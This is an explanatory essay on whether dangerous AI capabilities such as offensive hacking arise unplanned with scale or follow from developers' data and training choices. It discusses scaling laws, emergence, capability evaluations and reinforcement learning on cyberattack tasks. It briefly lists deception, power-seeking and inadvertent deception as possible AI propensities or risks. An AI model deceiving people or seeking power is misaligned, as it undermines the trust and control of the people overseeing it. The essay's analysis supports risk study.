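# Do dangerous AI capabilities emerge unplanned, or follow from training-data and design choices?

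## How a model acquires abilities, and what "unplanned" can mean

General-purpose AI models learn from very large collections of text, images and other data, and can then carry out many kinds of task, from translation to software engineering. Some of their abilities could help cause severe harm. For example, a model that writes working software can also help a criminal write malware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological or chemical weapon.

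Some researchers regard dangerous abilities as by-products of scale and general skill that often surprise developers, while others trace most of them to decisions about training data, training tasks and design. Which view is right affects how governments and companies should classify AI risks, because many of their schemes rely on testing a model after some or all of its training.

Both views have some support, because developers choose a great deal about a model but do not program its abilities directly. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic explains that its Claude models learn their own strategies during training rather than being programmed directly, and that the company does not understand how they do most of what they do.

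### From raw data to a working system

Developers start by deciding which websites, books and code collections to use, in what proportions, and what to take out. Removing material so that a model does not learn from it is called data filtering, and some teams use it to exclude text that contains dangerous knowledge. Many developers also generate synthetic text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole process for six open models. The pretraining data included about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text. The team chose its mixture of sources by predicting how each candidate would affect scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) at full scale, so the abilities it wanted influenced the data before training began. Still, nobody reads trillions of tokens, and any collection that large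 contains a lot of text that no one selected individually.

Pretraining comes next and uses most of the computing power. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make the correct token more probable. The developer sets the model's size and architecture, the amount of data and the speed of adjustment. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. But the procedure does not specify which skills the model should learn. Abilities that help prediction tend to develop, and internet text records the results of human argument, calculation and recall. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that a model that gets better at predicting such text also gets better at modelling the products of human thought.

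Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialised material such as code and mathematics. Developers openly target particular abilities at this stage. The K2-Horizon team, for example, shifted the data towards the abilities it wanted in the final model and included records of AI agents (models that act through software tools) at work. The choice of mid-training data can determine whether later training succeeds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, but failed entirely on Meta's Llama. The guide attributes the difference to the reasoning-heavy text in Qwen's mid-training.

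Post-training turns the result into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the outputs that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with an automatic check. A typical training environment for programming gives the model a piece of software and a task, runs tests on the model's code, and rewards the model if they pass, which makes similar attempts more likely. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers used only prompts with programmatic checks at this stage. The K2-Horizon team trained five specialised versions of its largest model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when to abstain. The team then merged them, tested the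 merged model, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations aimed at the gaps the tests found.

The developer thus picks the tasks and defines success, and the training process determines how the model achieves it. The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers supplied incentives without explicitly teaching problem-solving methods, and during training the model produced longer and longer chains of reasoning, in which it reviewed its own work and systematically explored alternatives. But reinforcement learning reshapes attempts that a model already makes and, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". The contrast between Qwen and Llama fits that account well. A strategy can therefore be new to the developer even though its components came from earlier training.

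A finished model can still gain abilities. Developers use software called scaffolding to connect it to web search, memory and code execution, and they can let it use more computation for intermediate reasoning before it answers. None of this changes the model's parameters, but the resulting system can do things that the model alone cannot. Other people can make some of these choices too, since a customer can build new scaffolding and anyone who downloads an open model can train it further.

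The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, whereas earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. Explicit choices of task therefore play a larger part in how models acquire abilities. That part is hard to check because the public knows little about how companies develop most of the leading models, and a release as open as K2-Horizon is an exception.

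### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model can do when asked and equipped to do it. A dangerous capability is one that could help cause severe harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among these knowledge useful for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, along with manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. A propensity is something a model tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in similar words. For example, a model that can break into a server may never do so unasked, and a model prone to overstepping its instructions may lack the skill to do much damage.

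Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For a capability, they use a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so success is likely only when the propensity is within a certain range. Suppose a system must choose between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a one per cent chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. Reckless and timid systems both miss it, even though they can calculate the expected values.

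Regulators also distinguish capabilities from propensities. The European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (GPAI means general-purpose AI) lists fourteen kinds of capability, including offensive cyber capabilities, and ten kinds of propensity, including lawlessness and power-seeking. It lists access to tools separately, under "affordances". Capabilities and propensities may also have different causes. For example, a developer could plan a skill carefully and still be surprised by how the model uses it.

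Researchers infer a model's capabilities from its performance on tests. Kearns reviews how test scores can mislead: the model may have seen the questions during training, the answer key may contain errors, or a trivial rewording may change the result. Elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, matters just as much. The worst behaviour an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on what the model could do. An ability that seems to arrive with a new model may therefore have been present in the old one, where a better prompt or tool would have revealed it.

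### Three meanings of "emergent"

People who believe that dangerous abilities arise unplanned often call them emergent. The word can refer to at least three claims: that an ability appears abruptly as models grow, that nobody explicitly trained the model for it, or that nobody predicted it.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, trace the first two uses through the research literature and find that both also involve surprise. The abrupt sense goes back to Wei and colleagues, who in 2022 defined emergent abilities as those absent from smaller models and present in larger ones. In a much-cited case, accuracy on three-digit addition was 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Other researchers have called legal or analogical reasoning emergent only because the model had no explicit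 training in it.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. An ability can improve steadily for a year and still surprise a developer who never measured it, and a skill that a developer trains on purpose can appear suddenly. Some writers now specify what they mean by "emergent". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the word for strategies that designers did not encode or anticipate, and explicitly assumes no abrupt transition.

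Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, distinguish two kinds of ability that a model was "not trained for explicitly". In the first, the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the ability. In the second, the data contained relevant material, but the developers were unaware of it. ChatGPT's plausible-looking chess moves, for instance, are unsurprising given how many game records the web contains. Rogers and Luccioni found no evidence for any ability of the first kind, and noted that outsiders cannot look for such evidence when a company keeps its data secret. The distinction matters for the dispute because an ability learned from unnoticed data is unplanned but still a consequence of the data.

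Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word for something stricter. In complexity science, a system has emergent properties when a new and much shorter description suffices to predict its behaviour, as the equations of fluid flow do without following each molecule. They offer five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

- Scaling: adding more components produces a new internal organisation.
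- Criticality: the system reorganises rapidly, as in a phase transition.
- Compression: the system forms condensed internal representations and uses them.
- Novel bases: it discovers a small "alphabet" of elements for encoding regularities.
- Generalisation: what it acquired on one task serves it on others.

For Krakauer and colleagues, neither abruptness nor surprise makes a property emergent without a change inside the system. They also separate "knowledge-out" systems, such as a quartz crystal whose electrical properties arise from simple atoms that no one designed for the purpose, from "knowledge-in" systems, which take their structure from a rich environment. Language models are knowledge-in systems, and if extensive training has in effect programmed a property into a model, they would be reluctant to call it emergent. They judge the evidence for emergence in language models provocative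 but incomplete.

Their five criteria are useful for studying the inside of a network, but they don't show whether anyone planned an ability. An ability could meet all five even if a developer intended it, or meet none and still surprise everyone.

### Why scaling laws do not settle the matter

One part of training is very predictable. Scaling laws relate a model's average prediction error, or loss, to the resources that go into it. In a simple form,

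L = kC^(−α),

where L is the loss, C the amount of computation, and k and α constants that researchers fit to past training runs. With α at 0.05, ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and the next tenfold increase cuts it by 11 per cent again. The regularity can hold across quite different models: four K2-Horizon models, spanning nearly a tenfold range of sizes, followed almost identical loss curves after normalisation. But the loss is an average over every kind of text. If a skill affects one token in a million, a model can go from hopeless to perfect at it while the average barely moves.

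Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied individual skills in small language models. They compared ten training runs, each starting from different random values, at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The skill appeared suddenly, at a different point in each run, and earlier on average in larger models. These toy tasks are much simpler than hacking, but they show that chance can affect when a model acquires a skill, and that a smooth average across runs can hide sudden jumps in individual runs.

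### Four questions in place of one

The question of whether an ability was planned combines four questions that can have different answers: whether the developer intended the ability, whether the developer could have foreseen it, whether it appeared abruptly, and whether another choice could have prevented it.

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants a model that repairs software. The developer builds 50,000 training tasks, each with a faulty program, a description of the symptom and a failing test, and rewards the model when its repair makes the test pass. No task involves looking for unknown faults. After training, however, the model is very good at finding them in programs that everyone believed were sound. An attacker needs this ability, along with the ability to exploit the faults.

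An ability can be called unplanned because the developer did not intend it. Evidence of what a team intended is in its planning documents, its task lists and the benchmarks it chose to improve. If a team picked its tasks by their effect on a fault-finding score, fault-finding was a target, whatever the product announcement called it.

Any experienced programmer could have predicted that training a model to fix bugs would also make it better at finding them. A failing test shows a symptom but not the faulty line, so every successful repair includes a successful search. How good the model would become, and how soon, is much harder to forecast, so a developer might expect the ability and still be surprised by its strength.

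Nothing so far shows whether the ability appeared abruptly. To find out, the developer would have to save copies of the model at intervals during training and test each on the same set of programs with hidden faults. Scores might climb from 12 to 19 to 27 per cent, or stay near zero and then jump. A team that tests only the finished model will see a jump in either case.

Whether the developer could have prevented the dangerous ability depends on what it could have done differently and how much work that would have taken. It could have marked the faulty line in every task, so that training rewarded only repair. If a second model trained that way repairs code just as well but is much worse at finding faults, the dangerous ability was unintended, foreseeable and easy to avoid. If the second model finds faults equally well, the ability probably comes from the code and bug reports used in pretraining,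 and filtering those out might also make the model worse at repair. Changing an earlier stage of training also takes more computation. Post-training for the largest K2-Horizon model took 13.3 days of running time, whereas a new pretraining corpus would mean repeating pretraining, which uses most of the computation.

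## The case that abilities appear unplanned as models grow

The view that abilities appear unplanned took its present form in 2022. Most of its vocabulary and best-known examples come from two papers published that year.

### The papers of 2022

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a paradox. Developers can predict quite precisely how a model's average loss will fall with more computation, data and parameters, and can use that prediction to justify an expensive training run, but they cannot predict which particular things the bigger model will be able to do. The paper compares this to weather forecasting, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

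Besides three-digit addition, they pointed to Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, where guessing would score 25. The version with 280 billion scored 60 per cent. Because of the almost fiftyfold gap in size, these scores cannot show how suddenly performance improved. Google's code-writing models allow a closer comparison. The share of their programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

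Their other argument does not depend on abilities appearing suddenly. A language model accepts any input, so some of its abilities stay unknown until someone tries the right prompt. They tested a task that they thought no language model should perform, predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They described defendants from Broward County, Florida, to models of several sizes and compared the predictions with what had happened. Accuracy rose with size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time. COMPAS, an algorithm designed for this purpose, was right 66 per cent of the time. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend at 2.21 times the rate for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Both are unreliable predictors, and the prompts included a few worked examples, so the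 experiment is weak evidence of a hidden ability. But the model was nearly as accurate as a specialised tool at a task its developer had not tried to teach it.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that appeared only in larger models. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

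A more instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 performed at chance level. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design but a larger scale, using 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations. GPT-3's developers had misjudged what would overcome the failure, despite examining it closely.

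Wei and colleagues claimed less than many later accounts suggest. They did not say that an ability needs a fixed scale, or that scale is the only cause. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM performed above chance while two models more than twice its size did not, and Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason. They allowed that some abilities might never appear, such as those for tasks far removed from the training data. They also warned that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how other researchers later used this point to dispute the claim of sudden jumps.

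They did, however, call these abilities unpredictable in a further sense, because nobody had explicitly included the tasks in pretraining and nobody knew the full range of tasks the models could perform. They suggested that risks might emerge in the same way, including inadvertent deception and the production of harmful content. These were possibilities for future models rather than findings.

### Why a general goal produces skills nobody requested

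Pretraining rewards correct prediction, so it favors skills that improve prediction, whether or not the developer asked for them. A model can better predict the rest of a bug report if it can follow the program, and the rest of a physics solution if it can do the algebra.

Wei and colleagues offered two tentative reasons why a larger model would learn more such skills. More parameters allow a model to memorise more facts. And a problem that requires *n* sequential steps may require a network whose number of layers grows at least in proportion to *n*, in which case a shallower network would fail however much text it was trained on. They did not consider either reason a full explanation of why an ability appears when it does.

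Skills can also combine. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises research that traced this in very small models. A model with no intermediate layers can learn only which token tends to follow which. With one layer of attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier parts of the text, it can also learn patterns with gaps. With two layers, it can feed the output of one component into another, which makes a new procedure possible. Suppose the name "Marlow Quill" appears early in a text and "Marlow" appears again later. One component finds the earlier "Marlow", and another uses what came after it to predict "Quill". This pair of components, called an induction head, works even for names the model has never seen before.

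Kendiukhov reports that in a study of 34 models, every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed. The models also became much better at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern or task from the prompt. The developers had trained the models only for better prediction, but the models acquired a general method that users could apply to their own tasks.

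If skills combine freely, a developer cannot examine every combination. Fifty skills make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, though most of those groups would be useless. In the small models, skills built on each other without anyone planning it. But a copying mechanism in a tiny network is far simpler than an attack on a computer system, so dangerous skills in large models may not arise in the same way.

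### The same skill for good and bad ends

Even a skill that the developer wanted can be dangerous when someone else uses it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argue that whether an action is harmful may depend almost entirely on circumstances that nobody can see during development. For example, a propagandist can write disinformation with the same copywriting skill that a company uses for its internal messages. They also imagine a general assistant that can help scientists design new vaccines and, for the same reason, can predict which variants of a pathogen would escape vaccine immunity.

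This dual-use argument is why the position's defenders doubt that a developer could simply decline to build the dangerous part, since an attempt to stop bad uses will nearly always obstruct some good ones. But the argument concerns how a skill is used more than where it comes from. A company that trains a model intensively on debugging has planned that skill, even if it objects to people later using it to break into software. Dual use therefore supports the claim that developers do not intend the harm more strongly than the claim that they do not intend the ability.

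### From surprise to testing

Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, used these observations to argue for regulation. They called the central difficulty of regulating AI the "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone predicting or detecting them, both during development and after release.

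The argument starts from Ganguli and colleagues' point that overall performance improves smoothly but particular abilities can improve suddenly, so a developer cannot predict them from the general trend. The developer also cannot find them all by testing, because a general model might excel at too many tasks to test. After release, the model keeps gaining abilities as customers fine-tune it, discover better prompts and connect it to tools. A developer that does not know about an ability cannot design a safeguard specifically for it. A model can also spread quickly. When Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in 2023, users posted the model's parameters on several websites within a week.

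Anderljung and colleagues conclude from this that regulation has to address the model itself. They argue that rules for particular settings, such as policing or power stations, are not enough, because the people most likely to exploit an unexpected ability include criminals and hostile governments. They propose that developers test for dangerous capabilities during and immediately after training, bring in outside experts, and repeat a lighter assessment regularly after release, for example every three months.

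Much of the evidence that developers discover abilities late comes from GPT-3. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a news report of remarks by Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who co-founded Anthropic. Amodei recalled that during training the team unexpectedly found GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python. After release, they learned from a user's tweet that it could also build websites in JavaScript. He worried that a developer could make a model very good at cyberattacks "and not even know that I've made that".

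These anecdotes show real surprise, but Italian, Python and the game records that ChatGPT learned chess from are all common on the web. Better knowledge of the data might have prevented the surprise.

Chain-of-thought prompting is harder to explain that way. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking a model to write out intermediate steps could greatly improve its results. Studying the training data would not obviously have revealed how much the prompt would help. *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives another example, in which the evaluation organisation METR found that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain tasks for AI agents.

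In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), who included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, set out how developers should test for dangerous capabilities. They warn that developers may produce models skilled in deception, hacking or weapons design "without actively seeking these capabilities". They recommend testing weaker models for early signs of danger before a large training run, then testing again at intervals during the run, before release and after release. If the results are alarming, they say, the developer should pause and find out why. It can then change the data, the training tasks or the architecture, or train a smaller model.

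Shevlane and colleagues think developers often fail to foresee a dangerous ability, but they also expect that different training choices could remove it. Both can be true, because an ability that nobody foresaw can still depend on the training data.

Shevlane and colleagues assume that nobody can list in advance what a model will be able to do. This weakens their proposal, because it leaves unclear what testers should look for. They do list nine dangerous capabilities, including offensive hacking, persuasion and acquiring weapons. They are therefore best understood as claiming that people can name the kinds of ability to worry about, but cannot say which model will have them or how strong they will be. The tests do not cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and Shevlane and colleagues accept this, calling evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

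*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a problem with testing general-purpose systems. Testing seems necessary because these systems have no set task, but for the same reason evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and those scores are often only loosely related to performance on a specific job.

### Defenders in 2025 and 2026

The most prominent recent statement of this view is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report lists as a technical obstacle to managing risk the fact that "new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably", which can happen even while overall performance improves steadily. It attributes this partly to training objectives, such as predicting the next word, that capture only some of what the developer wants.

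The report again uses arithmetic as its example. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. The jump came from a new way of prompting rather than from growth, so it is better evidence that developers underestimate their models than that size produces sudden abilities. The report also acknowledges that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are, and it cites experiments in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge.

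Company practice is broadly consistent with this position. The developers that added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution could not determine what their finished models could do, so they are unlikely to have predicted it accurately before training. But companies' safety frameworks, which link safeguards to measured capabilities, do not show whether the companies planned those capabilities, because a developer has good reason to test even a skill it trained on purpose.

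Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also see predicting harmful capabilities as a reason to study emergence, though they use the word in Krakauer and colleagues' stricter sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more modestly that developers may not anticipate every application of a model and that new tools or instructions can change what it accomplishes, so evaluations have to test the system as people actually use it. That conclusion does not depend on any theory of how the ability arose.

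### What the position needs and what it can give up

The position holds even if abilities improve steadily, because a developer can still misjudge how soon one will become dangerous. The reoffending experiment, which involved no sharp threshold, illustrates the problem as well as three-digit addition does.

Defenders of this view can also accept that scale alone does not create abilities, as Wei and colleagues did from the start, and that the training data contained relevant material. They can accept that some dangerous abilities are intended. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately leave narrow models out of their proposal, including a drug-discovery system that researchers instructed to search for toxic molecules and that identified more than 40,000 candidates. In such cases somebody intends or at least foresees the harm, and more targeted laws can apply. The unpredictability may also be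 temporary. The same group hopes researchers will find scaling laws that forecast dangerous capabilities from a model's data, algorithm and computation.

The position depends on the claim that developers, using current methods, fail to foresee specific abilities that matter for safety. The early evidence for this mostly concerns harmless skills. Ganguli and colleagues described their own examples of sudden improvement as "relatively anodyne", and it is an inference that hacking ability would emerge in the same way as skill with addition or word meanings.

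The evidence would also be stronger if more of it included forecasts recorded in advance. Without them, it is hard to tell whether an ability was unpredictable or whether nobody had tried to predict it. Anderljung and colleagues note that Gopher, Chinchilla and later GPT-4 all exceeded forecasters' recorded predictions for MMLU, but those predictions concerned the pace of progress on a broad test, not the arrival of a particular dangerous skill.

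The case for testing depends little on whether developers failed to look for a dangerous ability or could not have foreseen it, because either way they may release a model without noticing the ability. The distinction matters much more for prevention, because developers who could have foreseen the ability by examining their data and training tasks could also have considered changing the data or tasks before training began.

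## The case that abilities follow from choices about data and design

The opposite view is that a model's abilities come from the data and training tasks its developers choose. Some of its supporters say that the data determine what a model can do, whatever its architecture. Others say only that no model has been shown to have an ability that goes beyond its training data. A more recent claim, which matters most for dangerous skills, is that a sharp gain in a single field usually means the developer trained for it.

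### Data as the main cause

James Betker (2023) argues in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour, and that architecture and training settings affect only how efficiently the model comes to approximate that dataset. On this view, "ChatGPT" and "Claude" are names for datasets. Betker had been at OpenAI for almost a year, had trained a great many generative models, and was struck by how similar they turned out. With the same dataset, enough parameters and enough training time, nearly every model converged on the same behaviour. Image generators with quite different internal designs produced the same images. The models also learned details that nobody would think to teach, such as which photos people are likely to take.

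Betker was reporting an impression from his work and gave no measurements. His claim also leaves a large role for scale, because a model with too few parameters never reaches the common end point. The claim is therefore compatible with the 2022 findings that large models had abilities small ones lacked. On his account, the dataset limits what a model can learn, and scale determines how much of that it learns.

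It is hard to separate the effects of model size and training data because developers usually increased both together. Rogers and Luccioni compare BERT, a Google language model from 2018, with the later PaLM. PaLM has about 1,500 times as many parameters, but it was also trained on 780 billion tokens, compared with roughly 3.3 billion for BERT. Accuracy on a test that asks models to judge whether one sentence follows from another rose from 70.1 to 95.7 per cent, and nobody knows how much each change contributed. Rogers and Luccioni suspect that people underestimate the contribution of data. When a model does badly in some area, developers commonly collect, label or synthesise more data for it, which in effect adds human knowledge by hand.

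Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, also argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress. The main exceptions he allows are reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and mid-training, and he notes that both depend heavily on their datasets. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small-scale test that combined public model recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. In that test, data accounted for most of the pretraining progress.

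Betker wrote before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a standard stage of training. A model in that stage learns from its own attempts, so it has no fixed dataset to approximate. His claim still holds only if "data" includes the tasks and the automatic checks. This extension is reasonable because developers choose those too, but it makes the claim much broader.

### What nobody outside can check

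Rogers and Luccioni make a more cautious argument about what can be proved. They found researchers using "emergent" in at least four ways, two of them opposites: an ability the model was not explicitly trained for, and an ability it learned from its pretraining data. Outsiders cannot check that a skill was absent from the training data if the data is secret. Even with open data, Rogers and Luccioni knew of no method for tracing a particular output to the training data behind it, though researchers have since begun to trace some skills to their sources.

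Writing new test questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because a question can be new to its author and still closely resemble something in the training data. In three popular question-answering benchmarks, about 30 per cent of the test questions had near-duplicates in the benchmark's own training set, which is tiny compared with a language model's. Some training data may not be on the public web. Until spring 2023, OpenAI's default policy allowed it to train on what customers sent through its API, and those customers included researchers testing their hardest cases. One team wrote new questions for GPT-4, checked them against public web data, and concluded that the model had a very advanced grasp of what other people think and believe, but at least two later studies concluded the opposite.

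Some people cite emergent properties as a reason to think that language models threaten humanity's existence. In *A sanity check on emergent properties*, Rogers replies that abilities beyond the training data remain unproven.

This argument puts the burden of proof on those who claim emergence. It does not show that any given ability was in the data, which depends partly on what counts as being there. A model might read thousands of bug reports, manuals on computer memory and descriptions of old attacks, then combine them into an attack that nobody has tried. The data would contain every part of the attack but not the attack itself. A strict sceptic would say that the model learned it from data, but a developer deciding whether to release the model would still be surprised. Rogers and Luccioni partly concede this when they write that, if "emergent" just means that the developers were unaware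 of the relevant data, language models are "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web".

### Sharp gains as a sign of targeted training

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of its ability to attack software. Millidge suspected that Mythos had this ability because it was the first model whose developer had seriously used reinforcement learning to train it to carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. He thought the announcement encouraged people to credit a research breakthrough or a larger pretraining run instead. He stressed that his explanation was speculative and that he had no inside information.

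Millidge considers hacking almost ideal for this kind of training. Developers have a huge variety of software for models to practise on, much of it free. Checking whether an attack succeeded is far easier than devising one, so developers can automate the reward. Anthropic also already had the isolated computer systems this training needs, having built them to train models on ordinary programming. More speculatively, Millidge suggests the company could have converted its own safety tests into training environments. A test of whether a model can break into a system already contains a target and a way to detect success, which is most of what a training task needs.

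He expects such training to work quickly because models have a lot of spare capacity. In his experience, even small models can reach skill levels that previously required the best models, which had over a trillion parameters. The main obstacles are building the environments and giving the model enough worked examples for it to succeed sometimes at the start.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning explains why those first successes matter. In a common method, the model attempts the same task many times and the algorithm compares the scores. In a simplified version, it strengthens or weakens each attempt in proportion to

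rᵢ − r̄,

where rᵢ is the score of attempt *i* and r̄ is the average. If 2 of 64 attempts succeed and score 1, while the others score 0, the average is about 0.03. Each success then gets a weight of 0.97 and each failure −0.03, so the model shifts towards whatever worked. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing.

Chris Barber and JS Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for a January 2026 newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Several wanted training tasks that a model already solves at least 2 to 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that solves a task 2 per cent of the time has a 73 per cent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73). At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is only 6 per cent. On Millidge's account, Mythos's programming skills let it succeed at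 hacking often enough to learn from practice, which then raised its success rate. A developer that trained a model this way would also have known about the ability early, because it has to track success rates to choose suitable tasks.

Millidge's main evidence is the uneven pattern of Mythos's test results. The model improved enormously at hacking and substantially at programming, but less in most other areas, and in some it did worse than existing models. Millidge thinks Mythos was probably much larger than earlier models, but he argues that a larger pretraining run brings broad, modest gains and so does not explain such a concentrated improvement. Mythos also made a large gain on a test in which the model has to follow links through a very long list of random codes. Millidge similarly suspects that this gain came from practice on similar synthetic tasks, though some observers took it as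 a sign of a new architecture.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a related practice in *2025 LLM Year in Review*. He wrote that most benchmarks have answers a program can check, so they can easily be used as training environments too, and that development teams inevitably build environments that closely resemble them. Later releases also fit Millidge's account. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* attributes the improvements from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, entirely to post-training, because the two versions in each pair share a pretrained model.

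But an uneven pattern can have other causes. A model cannot improve much on a test where its score is already near the maximum. Hacking also depends on programming, and an attack with many steps fails if any step fails, so a moderate improvement in programming could greatly increase the number of successful attacks. ChinaTalk notes that training environments for coding also make models better at finding exploits. Mythos's results therefore suggest targeted training in programming or something close to it, but they do not show that the training tasks included attacks.

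This case is stronger if skills transfer poorly between tasks, because a model that became much better at hacking would then probably have practised hacking. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) quotes Chetan Rane of Scale AI, a company that helps developers train models. Rane says that reinforcement learning produces some generalisation but with "fundamental limitations", and that models are diverging as developers concentrate on different kinds of work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people do not need to rehearse every piece of software they might use, whereas developers are paying for models to do roughly that. But these comparisons mostly concern distant skills, and repairing faulty code is much closer to exploiting it than programming is to accounting.

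Millidge also forecast that developers of open models could probably match Mythos's hacking ability within about a year, by around April 2027. They would need comparable computing power if the ability depended mainly on the size of the model, but they could rebuild the training environments fairly easily if it depended on those. He therefore thinks the fact that such training works so well, which anyone could infer from the announcement, is the most dangerous information, rather than Mythos's parameters. He supported Anthropic's decision to use the time before others caught up to help secure important software. His forecast coming true would not confirm his explanation, because open models could also catch up by learning from the outputs of stronger models.

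### The market in training environments

Developers buy materials to train their models in particular skills. ChinaTalk gives the example of a company that wants its model to make better slides. The company can order a copy of PowerPoint from a data vendor, along with a scoring guide that consultants and designers helped write, and have the model practise until its slides improve.

Barber and Denain report that a simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Most individual training tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, and developers pay for them partly to keep their methods secret. The secrecy that Rogers and Luccioni complained about therefore covers training tasks as well as text.

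Total spending on environments is much less certain. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimated Anthropic's annual spending on environments for coding and computer use at only tens of millions of dollars, and projected that it would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Figures for data vendors cover more than environments. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, the vendor Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from companies that make foundation models. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites an estimate that China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million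 a year with American data firms, but gives no separate figure for environments.

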